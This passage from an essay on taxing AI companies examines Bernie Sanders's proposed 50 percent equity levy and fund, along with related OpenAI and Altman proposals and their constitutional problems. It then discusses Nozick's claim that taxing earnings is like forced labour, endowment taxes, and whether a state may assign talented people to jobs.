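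Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so Alphabet could not keep AI and advertising in the same company. An entity in any other line of business could not own the separated company, so Microsoft could not keep its 27 percent stake in OpenAI. Read literally, the rule might prevent a bank from owning shares in an AI company.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would elect as many directors as its votes allowed, and those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. Since 50 percent is just short of a majority,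 the commission could block any measure put to shareholders but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less the cost of running it. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate of $1,000 for each American, roughly 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund divided among all Americans. But the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. Congress would decide how to divide the money between cheques and services such as health care, education and housing.

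Finding the cash might be difficult too. If investors valued Firm X at 20 times its annual profit, it would be worth $3 trillion and the fund's half would be worth $1.5 trillion. Five percent of that is $75 billion, or half of Firm X's $150 billion profit. Since the fund would receive only half of any dividends, Firm X would have to pay out its entire profit to supply that much, leaving nothing for new investment. A company losing money would have nothing to pay out. The fund could sell shares, but the public would gradually lose its votes.

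Sanders released the text on June 18, 2026, without a bill number. He told Fortune (2026) that he had no official cosponsors, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. But Fortune notes that President Trump has also proposed taking stakes in AI companies, without specifying how large. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put them into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

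### The tax on new shares

The bill would affect future investment mostly through a less noticed rule that requires a covered company to give the Treasury an equal number of shares whenever it issues more. If this rule had applied to Anthropic when it sold $81.3 billion of stock, the company would have had to give the Treasury another $81.3 billion of stock for free.

Suppose the Treasury owns half of a company worth $900. The company wants to sell new shares to raise $100 for a project that will be worth $100. The new investors insist on $100 worth of shares, and the Treasury receives the same number of shares free. The company is now worth $1,000, of which the new investors own $100 and the Treasury owns $500. The original private shareholders are left with $400, down from $450. For them to break even, the project would have to be worth $200.

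A project funded from the company's own profits would not have this problem, because half of those profits already belong to the Treasury. The Treasury would share the cost and the return equally with the private shareholders, much as a government does under a cash-flow tax. The rule would therefore harm young companies that depend on selling shares more than established, profitable ones. It could also push companies to borrow more, making them more likely to go bankrupt.

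The same rule applies to shares that companies give their staff. To give an engineer $100,000 in stock, a company would have to issue $200,000 in new shares, so it would probably pay more in cash and less in stock. Sanders presumably included the rule to stop companies from shrinking the public's stake by issuing more shares. A simpler solution would be to let the Treasury's percentage fall when outside investors put in new money at a fair price. The Treasury would lose nothing, because it would own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

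### Smaller stakes

Two tax-law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposed a milder version before Sanders did. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, published in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law*, they call for a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies that own generative AI. They leave the rate to Congress but do not want the public to have a controlling stake. To give the public a 10 percent stake, a company with 900 shares would issue another 100.

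They describe three ways to give the public shares. A company could issue the same kinds of shares it already has, as in Sanders's bill. This is simple, but it gives the public a stake in every business the company runs, and voting rights that differ from company to company. The company could put its AI into a separate entity and hand over part of that entity, although insiders would have more chances to keep its value down. Or the law could define a new type of share with fixed rights to profits, votes or board seats.

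They favor a tax paid in shares partly because a company owes it even if it has never made a profit, whereas income tax may arrive years late. A stake in the parent company also covers its profits abroad. They concede that the tax would slow AI development, because investors would own less of what they paid for and public representatives might delay some projects, but they consider the harms of AI more serious. Their argument that AI stocks have done well enough to withstand another tax is less convincing. High share prices show that investors expect large profits under the present rules, but they are little guide to how investors would respond to losing a substantial part of those profits.

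OpenAI has also proposed a public fund, but has been vaguer about who would pay for it. The proposal appears in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and described as exploratory. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the fund would get its money. He adds that Sam Altman has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares.

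Altman's rate is much lower than Sanders's 50 percent, but it would apply every year. If a company gave up 2.5 percent of its shares each year, its private shareholders would own half of it after about 27 years. An investor who needed a 10 percent annual return would need the company to grow by almost 13 percent a year. Unlike a one-time levy, the tax would also apply to every future investment in a covered company.

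In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* described a more concrete offer, in which OpenAI would donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares to start the fund. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares at the end of 2025 implies that the company was worth about $540 billion. Five percent of that is $27 billion, or roughly $80 per American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of the $27 billion each year, each person would get about $4 a year. Sanders's bill cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of sharing AI's wealth, but the statements it quotes endorse public funds or income payments, not giving up half of their stock.

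### Are shares better than cash?

The main advantage of shares is that their value follows AI's success. Suppose the government can take either $100 billion in cash from a company worth $1 trillion or 10 percent of its stock. If AI disappoints and the company falls to $200 billion, the stock is worth $20 billion, and the company has avoided a $100 billion cash payment when it could least afford one. If AI transforms the economy and the company rises to $5 trillion, the stock is worth $500 billion.

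Korinek and Lockwood regard government ownership of AI shares as a form of insurance. Governments that depend on taxing work will need other revenue most if AI replaces workers, which is also when AI shares are likely to be worth most. If AI turns out to be less important, the shares will pay little but the usual taxes will still work. The insurance is imperfect because AI could replace many workers while competition between AI companies kept their profits low. Most of the gains would then go to customers, and a fund that owned only AI companies would miss them. OpenAI's idea of also investing in businesses that use AI would capture some of those gains.

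*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, makes the stronger claim that if the companies' value fell, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would lose nothing it had paid for, but if Congress had used the fund to pay for health care and the fund halved in value, Congress would have to cut the programme or find the money elsewhere.

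Taking shares does not separate rent from the normal return. If the Treasury owned half of Firm X, its share of the annual profit would be $75 billion, of which $45 billion would be rent and $30 billion normal return. A 50 percent cash-flow tax would give the government the same share of profits, but the government would first have paid half the costs. Under an equity levy it pays none of them, so it also takes part of the reward for every past investment and every risk that happened to succeed.

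Critics therefore call Sanders's bill expropriation. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who distinguishes Sanders's fund from those of Norway and Alaska, which invest money from natural resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. Even if that gives the public a moral claim, it doesn't show that half is the right amount. If both passed the revenue threshold, a company that trained a model on other people's books would have to give up the same half as one that makes cooling equipment for robots used in its own factory trials.

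DeHaven's other objection is that a government can't regulate AI companies impartially while it owns part of them. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same concern about OpenAI's offer. Suppose safety officials want to delay a new model, and the delay would cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 1 percent. The fund would lose $70 billion, about $200 per American, and voters expecting a cheque would complain to politicians.

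The US government already has a milder version of this conflict, since its 21 percent tax on corporate profit gives it a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see ownership as an advantage because directors can learn about a danger and act on it before a regulator would. That might be true of directors whose legal duties include public safety, as in Sanders's bill. But the bill would also make the whole country financially dependent on the companies' success, and it is hard to predict which influence would be stronger. Non-voting shares would keep the government off the board, but it would still have an interest in high share prices.

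### Would the Constitution allow it?

An American equity levy would face two constitutional challenges. One arises under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. If a court decided that Sanders's levy was a taking rather than a tax, the government would have to pay the shares' full value of about $7 trillion, which would defeat the levy's purpose.

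Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares doesn't take anyone's existing shares and only reduces their value. They consider fungibility the most serious obstacle. An asset is fungible if one unit is as good as another, as with dollars. In a 1998 case about health care for retired coal miners, some Supreme Court justices suggested that a demand for money is a tax while a demand for a specific asset is a taking. Investors often treat publicly traded shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has decided whether they count as fungible for this purpose. A levy paid in private company shares would be harder to defend because those shares have no market price.

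The professors also rely on the 1929 case in which the Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but a 2015 ruling makes that precedent less useful to them. The Court held that the federal government had taken property when it ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. It distinguished the Maryland case because the oysters had belonged to the public before anyone harvested them, while the raisins were the growers' own. The raisin programme was not a tax, so the ruling does not settle the question. It does suggest that a court would look closely at Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource, and Congress can't make private property public just by declaring it so.

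A law could reduce the risk by stating the tax in dollars and letting companies choose between cash and shares. Sanders's bill instead accepts only newly issued shares. If companies had the choice, the public would no longer be guaranteed shareholder votes, which are one of his main reasons for wanting shares.

The second challenge concerns direct taxes, which Congress must divide among the states by population. Income taxes are exempt under the Sixteenth Amendment, but the Court has treated taxes on owning property as direct. If Sanders's levy counted as a direct tax, his state, Vermont, with about 0.19 percent of the population, would have to supply around $13 billion of the $7 trillion. Vermont has no AI industry nearly that large, so the tax would be unworkable.

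This is probably why the bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI "activity". An excise is a tax on doing something, such as selling whisky or running a business, and Congress doesn't have to divide it among the states by population. In 1911 the Court upheld a 1909 tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. Sanders could argue that his levy is a tax on running an AI business, with the company's stock used only to measure the amount. But the 1909 tax took 1 percent of a year's profit, and a one-time claim to half of a company looks much more like a tax on property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say their own levy might qualify as an excise but would probably be seen as a property tax in its economic effect.

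In 2024 the Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans' shares of undistributed foreign corporate profits, but said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax wealth. A state could avoid this problem, because the rule that direct taxes be divided among the states by population binds only Congress. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that California might adopt their tax on its own, though the companies could respond by leaving.

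## Is taxing what people earn a kind of forced labour?

A lawful tax may still wrong the people who pay it. The moral form of the conscription objection relies on Robert Nozick's comparison of taxes on earnings with forced labour, which he defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

Nozick believed that only a minimal state could be legitimate, meaning one that protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he started from the idea that people are separate from each other. Someone may reasonably put up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gains. But if a government makes one person sacrifice something so that another benefits, the first person is simply worse off. Nozick concluded that each person has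 rights that limit what others may do to them, however good the cause, and he called these limits side constraints.

### Nozick's argument

Suppose a carpenter works 40 hours a week at $50 an hour, and the government takes a quarter of her $2,000 to support people in need. The $500 it takes is her pay for ten hours. According to Nozick, this is like making her work those ten hours for someone else's purposes. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

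1. It is wrong to force people to work for the benefit of others.
2. Taking the earnings of ten hours' work is morally like forcing a person to work ten hours for the benefit of others.
3. A tax on earnings that supports people in need takes the earnings of some number of hours and uses them for the benefit of others.
4. Therefore such a tax is wrong for the same reason that forced labour is wrong.

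Nozick expected most of his opponents to accept step 1. In the chapter *Distributive Justice*, he remarks that even people who see nothing wrong with taxes would object to forcing unemployed hippies to work for the needy, or to making everyone work five extra hours a week. Brennan (2024) reads the argument as showing what Nozick's opponents are already committed to. Nozick admitted that it has no force against someone who thinks forced labour for a good cause is acceptable.

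In a footnote, he left open whether "on a par" means that such a tax is a kind of forced labour or only that it is similar enough for the comparison to be illuminating. The Fraser Institute's *Liberal and Socialist Conceptions of Distributive Justice* (2023), a guide from a Canadian free-market think tank, takes him to mean that the tax and forced labour are morally equivalent.

Nozick supports step 2 by imagining milder and milder kinds of forced labour. A government could order the carpenter to dig ditches for ten hours. It could let her choose between digging and painting, or among a hundred jobs, or let her do any job as long as she hands over the pay. Each order leaves her more freedom than the one before, but they all force her to work. A tax that takes ten hours' pay looks much like the last order.

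Nozick then compares two men with different tastes. One likes films and works an extra hour to pay for a ticket. The other likes sunsets, which are free, so he stops work to watch one. If an hour's work pays $20, a 25 percent tax takes $5 from the filmgoer and nothing from the man watching the sunset. Most people agree that the government may not seize the second man's free hour and make him work for the needy. Nozick asks why it may then seize part of what the first man earns in his hour. The two men have only chosen to spend an hour differently, but the tax falls on the one whose pleasure costs money.

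The rest of the argument concerns ownership. For Nozick, owning a thing mainly means having the right to decide what happens to it, within limits set by other people's rights. A knife's owner may decide where to keep it, but may not stab someone with it. Self-ownership gives each person the same right over their own body and work, and Nozick adds a right to the benefits of that work. He concludes that the tax makes other people part-owners of the carpenter, because it lets them decide what purposes part of her work will serve. In *Libertarianism*, Michael Sandel illustrates the argument with a state that may take 30 percent of a man's income. Such a state might as well direct him to spend 30 percent of his time working for it, and if it can do that, it is claiming a property right in him.

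### "She can choose her job, or not work at all"

The carpenter's freedom to choose her trade and her employer, which people in labour camps lack, does not by itself answer Nozick. Feser (2000), in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, points out that a slave whose master lets him choose between chopping wood, breaking rocks and painting the house is still a slave.

Her freedom to work less, or not at all, matters much more. Buchanan argues in *Unforced Errors* (2014) that an income tax cannot make anyone start work or stop anyone from quitting, cutting their hours or changing jobs. This exposes a gap between Nozick's series of milder and milder orders and the tax. The orders widen the carpenter's choice of jobs, but all of them, including the last, require her to work for ten hours. Under the tax, she can choose not to work and owe nothing.

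Feser tries to close the gap with the example of a slave who grows tomatoes. The master lets him idle all day but takes a third of whatever he grows. Feser thinks the slave is obviously working for someone else's purposes, even though he could stop.

The master in this example can withdraw the permission to idle at any time and can stop the man from leaving. Those powers would make the man a slave even if the master never took a tomato. Without them, he resembles a farmer who rents a field for a third of the crop. The farmer also owes nothing if he grows nothing, and few people would call his rent forced labour. Feser would probably answer that a landlord owns the field, while a modern state does not own the whole country. But then the complaint is that the state takes other people's property, not that it forces them to work.

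Feser thinks the argument needs no theory of property, only the assumption that citizens own some things and the state does not own everything. That assumption isn't enough, because a citizen can own her house, her tools and three quarters of her wages without owning the quarter that the government takes.

Buchanan concludes that the argument turns into a different claim, that taxation is theft. Current Affairs' *Why Taxation Is Neither Theft Nor Slavery* (2019) uses the example of a stolen wallet to make a similar point. The victim may have to work more to replace the money, but the thief won't punish him if he doesn't.

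A tax may lead people to work longer without forcing them to. Buchanan considers a woman who responds to a 20 percent tax by working five hours instead of four, so that she takes home the same amount. But she could also work four hours and buy less, and a rise in her rent would leave her with a similar choice. Other people respond to a tax by working less, which would be a strange effect of forced labour. Many people also voluntarily do the part of their work that pays the tax, contrary to Feser's claim. If the carpenter would gladly work 40 hours at her after-tax pay of $37.50 an hour, she works none of those hours unwillingly.

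The argument is stronger for the very poor. Suppose a cleaner earns $10 an hour, needs $400 a week to survive and has no other support. Without a tax she has to work 40 hours. With a 20 percent tax she has to work 50, and the government has forced her to work the extra ten hours almost as surely as if it had ordered her to. An exemption for basic needs would solve this problem, and Nozick meant his argument to cover taxes with such an exemption. Most earners are free to work less, which defeats the comparison with forced labour, but people whom a tax would push below subsistence are not.

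### Threats and commands

Nozick knew that people could avoid a tax by earning only enough for their basic needs. He argued that the tax still forces them, because others deliberately use the threat of force to limit their choices to paying the tax or living at bare subsistence.

Suppose a robber stands on a bridge and takes $10 from everyone who crosses. He doesn't force anyone to cross, but he does force people to choose between paying and staying at home, which wrongs them even if home is pleasant. A tax on earnings has the same structure. The government threatens people who earn money and don't pay, whereas a government that conscripts workers threatens people who refuse to work.

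The robber wrongs the travellers because the bridge isn't his and the money is theirs. If he owned the bridge and charged a $10 toll, they would face the same choice, but most people would see nothing wrong with it. Nozick builds this difference into his account of force. He holds that a tax forces people to work because whoever imposes it violates a side constraint against aggression. If collecting the tax is not aggression, it does not force anyone in this sense. So he has to show that the tax is wrong before he can call it forced labour, and he can't use the comparison to prove that it is wrong.

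The same distinction answers his question about the two men. The government can take $5 from the filmgoer just by collecting money he chose to earn, but it would have to make the second man do something to take his free hour. It may still be unfair that a man with cheap pleasures pays nothing. A government could tax him on what he might have earned, but that would come much closer to forcing him to work.

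### Kidnapped for a few hours a day

Moore (2021) gives a more recent defence in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, which shares its main title with Feser's article. Moore argues from a series of cases, some of which David Gordon recounted in Mises Wire. In the main one, taken from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a society of music lovers kidnaps you every day and connects your kidneys to a sick violinist for several hours, and he will recover in five years if this continues. Moore thinks you may disconnect yourself even though the violinist needs you. In another case, someone on an island has to work extra hours to support a person who can't work. Helping would be kind, but Moore thinks nobody may compel it.

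These cases are good objections to some popular defences of taxation. If everyone else in your village voted to connect you to the violinist, the vote would not make it right, so democracy alone cannot justify taking someone's labour. The benefits taxpayers receive cannot justify it either. Moore relies here on Nozick's principle that nobody may give people a benefit they did not agree to and then demand payment.

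But being kidnapped is not much like paying income tax. The music lovers come for you whatever you do, and they use your body. For the kidnapping to resemble a tax on earnings, they would have to leave you alone unless you chose to earn money, and then take some of that money for the violinist's treatment. Many people who would never force anyone to lend a kidney would accept that. The islander's case is closer, but only if he can stop working without being punished. Moore asks what right the government has to make people choose between paying a tax and earning less. The answer again depends on whether all the money belongs to the person who earned it.

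### The taxes that pay for a minimal state

Feser notes that Nozick allowed whatever taxes a minimal state needs to pay its police, judges and soldiers. But if taking ten hours' pay for the needy is like forcing someone to work ten hours, then taking two hours' pay for the police is like forcing that person to work two.

Nozick can't easily reply that taxpayers are buying protection, because on his own principle nobody may provide a service without the recipient's agreement and then send a bill. He might have hoped that people would pay voluntarily. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never says in the book whether a state needs compulsory payments to provide public goods such as national defence, which protect people whether or not they pay.

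One way out is to reject all taxation, as the economist Murray Rothbard did. Feser is sympathetic to this. When James Rolph Edwards raised the problem of public goods in a comment on his article, Feser replied that taxes can still be forced labour even if we need them to pay for police and courts. He is right, and his position is at least consistent. But anyone who accepts it has to give up the police and courts unless enough people volunteer to fund them.

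Most supporters of a minimal state don't go that far. Fleischer's *Death and Taxes* (2023) reports that they generally accept taxes for protection because people could otherwise enjoy it without contributing. A few also accept a little redistribution. Eric Mack, for example, argues that no plausible moral theory would require a person to die for the sake of someone else's property. A destitute person may therefore be justified in taking what she needs to survive, and a state can protect property by paying for a small safety net so that nobody is in that position.

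Nozick may also have thought forced labour was sometimes justified, as his former student Taliaferro (2011) suggested. In that case, calling a tax forced labour does not settle whether it is wrong. If preventing murder is important enough to justify forced labour, preventing starvation might be too. The minimal state's taxes therefore don't refute the comparison with forced labour, but they limit what it can prove, because anyone who accepts those taxes has to judge other taxes partly by what they fund.

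### Who owns the table?

Nozick's claim about part-ownership assumes that owning yourself includes owning everything you earn. Not everyone who believes in self-ownership accepts this. Taylor (2005) finds that liberals argue for a narrow definition of self-ownership and libertarians for a broad one.

A narrow definition of self-ownership might cover only control over your own body and work. Rizzo, Epstein and Schmidtz (2023), in *Justifying Taxation*, call the right to say no the core of liberalism, and a carpenter keeps that right when she pays income tax. The tax office can't order her to make another table or forbid her to retire. Similarly, a government that takes 10 percent of the price when someone sells a car doesn't own a tenth of the car or have a say in who drives it. A broad definition also gives the carpenter a right to all her income. The tax then violates her self-ownership,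 but only because the definition already included that income.

Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), separates the libertarian belief that people own themselves from the belief that they can come to own very unequal amounts of the outside world with an equally strong right. A carpenter owns her hands, but the table she makes also contains wood from a tree on someone's land. Even a strong form of self-ownership does not determine who owned the tree or what she owes for using it.

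Nozick recognised the difficulty. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke had suggested that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has only wasted the juice. He needed a separate theory of how people justly acquire and transfer what they hold, and the case against taxes on earnings depends on that theory too.

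Michael Otsuka's *Self-Ownership and Equality* (1998) uses an example to show how much the answer depends on outside resources. Two people will freeze without clothes, and the only material available is human hair. One has plenty of hair and can weave, while the other is bald and can't. Taking half of the weaver's clothes for the bald man would be very close to forced labour, because the clothes come entirely from the weaver's own body and work. But almost everything people make in practice also uses land, minerals or energy. If everyone has some claim to these, a society can let people use them on condition that they share part of what they earn, which makes the tax more like rent.

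Claims on the outside world can also go too far. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, imagines two people, Able and Infirm, who jointly own everything except themselves. Able can't dig a field without Infirm's permission, so owning himself does him little good. An ordinary income tax is much less restrictive, because the carpenter can buy wood and start work without getting permission from all her fellow citizens.

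Cohen and Otsuka's reply shows that self-ownership alone is not enough to condemn taxes on earnings. A libertarian can still argue that people are entitled to everything they earn, while critics deny that income before tax has any special standing. The comparison with forced labour can't settle that dispute, because it holds only if the libertarian is right.

### Did Nozick change his mind?

Nozick became less confident in some of these views. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he suggested a tax that would stop people from passing on wealth they had themselves inherited. If a woman inherited $1 million and died with $3 million, she could leave only the $2 million she had added. Salsman (The Independent Review, 2024) concludes that Nozick amended his view of taxation as forced labour and later endorsed inheritance taxes. But in 2001 Nozick told an interviewer that the rumours of his deviation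 from libertarianism were "much exaggerated."

This kind of tax is easier to reconcile with his original argument than it may seem. An heir did not work for her inheritance, so taxing it does not take the product of her labour, and she can still pass on everything she added herself. A grandparent who worked longer hours to make several generations rich has the strongest complaint.

### Which schemes would the argument reach?

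If Nozick's argument were sound despite these objections, it would apply most directly to taxes on pay. Income tax on the $40 billion that Firm X pays its staff would be on a par with forced labour, and so would income tax on nurses and bus drivers. But the proposals for taxing AI are mostly meant to tax something other than pay. If a government used a compute levy to replace part of its income tax, someone who accepted Nozick's argument should welcome the change, because the government would be taking the earnings of fewer hours of work.

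Taxes on profit are harder to classify because profits don't correspond to hours of work. Nozick wanted to extend his argument to interest and entrepreneurial profits, but he left that for a fuller discussion. Suppose Firm X pays $30 billion in tax on its $150 billion profit. An investor who bought her shares with savings from her wages can point to hours she once worked, but one who inherited his shares can't. A founder who worked for years on a small salary in return for a large stake has a stronger complaint than either, since the stake was most of her pay.

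An equity levy would affect some developers in a similar way. If an engineer took $100,000 of her pay in shares, and a 50 percent levy then doubled the number of shares, hers would be worth about $50,000. For Nozick, this would be much like taking half of that pay in tax. Because she had already done the work, she could not avoid the loss by working less, but the levy would not have forced her to do the work either.

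A compute levy has the weakest connection to anyone's labour. Under a 10 percent levy, Firm X would owe the same $18 billion whether its developers worked 30 hours a week or 60. The owner of a data centre could still object that the government was taking his property, but he would need a theory of who may own chips, land and electricity, and self-ownership does not provide one.

A token tax on final consumers would take money that people had worked for. If a household bought $100 of tokens and paid a 10 percent tax, its members would have had to earn another $10 to cover it. Nozick's filmgoer would be no better off if the government taxed his ticket instead of his wages, so if a wage tax is like forced labour, a ticket tax is too. By the same reasoning, the people forced to work by a token tax would mostly be those who use AI, whatever their jobs.

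The argument does not apply to a windfall clause. People can give up their rights by agreement, as boxers do when they agree to be punched. Enforcing contracts is one of the few jobs Nozick leaves to the state, so even his minimal state could make a firm that signed a windfall clause pay what it promised.

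## When would a scheme really force developers to work or hand over output?

The best reply to Nozick's comparison of income tax with forced labour is that people can avoid the tax by not earning. That reply doesn't work for an endowment tax, which taxes people on what they could earn, whether or not they earn it.

Suppose an AI researcher could earn $1 million a year at Firm X but would rather teach for $80,000. A 30 percent income tax would take $24,000 of her teaching salary and leave her $56,000. A 30 percent endowment tax, which is based on what she could earn, would take $300,000 whichever job she chose. Her teaching salary wouldn't cover that, so unless she had savings she would have to work at Firm X, where she would keep $700,000.

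She might be able to work less if Firm X hired her part-time. At the same rate of pay, about 16 weeks of work would cover the tax, and she could teach for the rest of the year. But few employers would offer a million-dollar job to someone who wants to leave in April.

### Why economists like the tax and Rawls rejected it

Economists are drawn to endowment taxes because nobody can reduce the bill by working less. James Mirrlees treated earning potential as the ideal thing to tax. He used actual income only as a stand-in, assuming that people generally earn about as much as they can.

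Sugin (2010), in *A Philosophical Objection to the Optimal Tax Model*, shows how an endowment tax, which is based on what people could earn, can force someone to change jobs. An investment banker earns $1 million and an equally able disaster-relief worker earns $40,000. A 3 percent endowment tax charges each of them $30,000, which leaves the relief worker $10,000 to live on. At 5 percent she owes $50,000, more than her whole salary, and has to find another job. The standard measure of a tax's economic cost shows no loss here, because it counts only what people do to avoid a tax, and nobody can avoid this one.

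The philosopher John Rawls accepted ordinary taxes but rejected this one. *Enslaving the Beachcomber* (Stark 2005) quotes his objection that it "would force the more able into those occupations" that paid enough to cover it. He thought this would interfere with their liberty to run their own lives within the limits of justice.

### The slavery of the talented

Ronald Dworkin, another philosopher who favoured redistribution, called a similar problem "the slavery of the talented". *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) explains it through Dworkin's example of shipwreck survivors who bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. If people's labour were auctioned too, the others would bid heavily for Adrian, a gifted farmer. To be free to write poetry, he would have to outbid them for his own time, which would take most of his shells. If he lost, the winners could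 make him farm.

Dworkin therefore keeps talents out of the auction and lets the survivors insure against low earning power before they know what they will be able to earn. Suppose a woman insures herself for a film star's income at a fixed premium, then learns that she could be a film star. She now has to act full-time to pay the premium. If the premium were a percentage of her actual income, she could become a mechanic and pay less. Dworkin expects most people to prefer the percentage premium, and he models a progressive income tax on it.

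Brown points out that the woman with the fixed premium is better off than Adrian. If Adrian loses the auction, other people own his labour and direct it. The woman only owes money, which her insurer can sue her for, but it cannot make her act, and she chose the policy. An endowment tax falls between these cases. Like the woman, the researcher who wants to teach owes money and nobody directs her work, but she never agreed to the debt.

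Cohen Christofidis (2004), in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources*, denies that the auction would enslave talented people in particular, because everyone's labour would be for sale. An untalented man who was outbid for his own labour would be no freer than Adrian.

Brown is more worried about the people who receive the insurance money. Under Dworkin's rules, a payout depends on what someone could earn, not on what they do earn. A man who can only just reach the insured income by working full-time gets nothing if he takes a lower-paid job he prefers, while a more talented woman can cut her hours and still live decently. If a government spent the proceeds of an AI tax on a benefit only for people who could prove they were unable to earn a certain wage, it would restrict their choice of work, even if the tax left every developer free. An unconditional payment would avoid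 this.

### Does rejecting an endowment tax mean accepting Nozick?

Stark thinks that anyone who accepts Rawls's objection to taxing endowments must also accept Nozick's objection to taxing wages. If it is wrong to interfere with a beachcomber who could have been a lawyer, it should also be wrong to interfere with a lawyer who wants the things her salary buys. Stark sees no difference in kind or degree between the two interferences, unless time on the beach is morally better than time at work. On this argument, anyone who rejects Nozick's objection should be willing to tax endowments.

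Suppose Ana and Ben could each earn $100,000, and the government needs $60,000 from the two of them. Ana works full-time because she wants to travel. Ben earns $20,000 and spends the rest of his time on the beach. An endowment tax would charge them $30,000 each. A 50 percent income tax would take $10,000 from Ben and $50,000 from Ana. The income tax lets Ben keep his free time, but Ana pays $20,000 more than she would under the endowment tax, a fifth of her annual pay. In Stark's view, the income tax shifts the loss of liberty from Ben to Ana without reducing it.

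This is a good argument about fairness, but it leaves out a difference in what the two taxes require. Ana can obey the income tax by letting her employer withhold part of her pay, and if she quits she owes nothing more. Under the endowment tax, Ben owes $10,000 more than he earns, so he has to find more work or break the law. Someone can recognize that difference without thinking that time at the beach is worthier than travel, and so can reject both the endowment tax and Nozick's comparison.

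The difference depends on Ben having no other money, because an endowment tax forces people to work only if they have no other way to pay it. An heir with $20 million could pay a $300,000 endowment tax from his investment income and never work.

### May a state order talented people into useful jobs?

A government could assign people to jobs instead of taxing them. G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who imagined Able and Infirm jointly owning the world, supported heavy taxes on talented people but rejected what he called "Stalinist forcing". Suppose a woman could be a surgeon but would rather be a gardener, and taxes have made the two jobs pay the same. The state could pay her more to operate, which would give up equality, or let her garden, which would leave patients worse off. Cohen hoped that in a just society she would choose surgery because she cared about equality, but he would not have the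 state order her to do it if she didn't.

His reason was that officials assigning jobs would have to find out private facts about people's abilities and preferences, and then use those facts to command them. Otsuka (2008), in *Freedom of occupational choice*, argues that this doesn't explain what is wrong with assigning jobs. As Marshall (2017) recounts in *Bringing About Equality*, Otsuka imagines that everyone's talents and preferences are already visible to all. Officials would not have to pry, but forcing the gardener to work in an operating theatre would still seem wrong.

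Otsuka's own explanation is self-ownership. He thinks people have strong rights over their bodies and labour but much weaker claims to an unequal share of natural resources, or of the income they earn by using them. The state may therefore tax the surgeon's income but may not assign her to surgery. Cohen couldn't use this explanation because he denied that people own themselves.

Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues in the opposite direction. If justice requires helping people who are worse off, and the state may take the surgeon's money to do so, Fabre sees no good reason in Cohen's work why the state may not also require her to operate. She argues that Cohen's premises give talented people a moral duty to choose socially useful work.

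Marshall replies to the usual objections. Officials would make mistakes about who should do what, but they also make mistakes when they use income to judge how well off people are, and if they don't act, the patients bear the harm. It would be better if the surgeon chose to help, but governments ban discrimination without waiting for employers to become kind. An egalitarian also can't easily say that the order would use the surgeon merely as a means, because taxes compel her to serve others too.

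In a note, Fabre adds that Nozick was right that supporters of compulsory taxes are committed to conscripting labour for limited periods, at least if justice means making sure that everyone has enough. Nozick concluded that the taxes were wrong, but Fabre concludes that some conscription is permissible.

Marshall replies that being forced into a job is usually a far heavier burden than losing income. A man forced to copy legal documents all day when he hates it has a much worse life than one who copies them by choice, while a man who pays a high tax can otherwise live as he likes. This is a good reason not to assign careers, but it is less convincing against short periods of service, since many people would rather work for the state for one week a year than lose half their income. Marshall's argument also depends on how unpleasant the work is, yet most people would object to ordering the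 gardener to perform surgery even if he turned out to enjoy it.

*Can liberal egalitarians protect the occupational freedom of the economically talented?* (2016) examines three defences of that freedom and rejects them all. It argues that Dworkin's point about envy isn't enough to rule out taxes that push people into particular jobs, and that Rawls lacks the theory to show that choosing an occupation is a basic liberty. Nor is it decisive that the necessary information would be difficult and unpleasant to gather. The article suggests that the wrong may lie in using people as means, an idea Fabre had already criticised. A defender could answer her that a tax uses the surgeon's money, while an order to operate uses the surgeon. But that answer relies on a special claim to one's own labour, which is close to what Otsuka meant by self-ownership.

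Apart from Fabre, these philosophers mostly agree that a state should not assign careers, but they disagree about why. The cases so far still suggest four questions for judging how closely a demand resembles an assigned job.

### Four questions about any demand

| Question | Income tax | Endowment tax | Assigned job |
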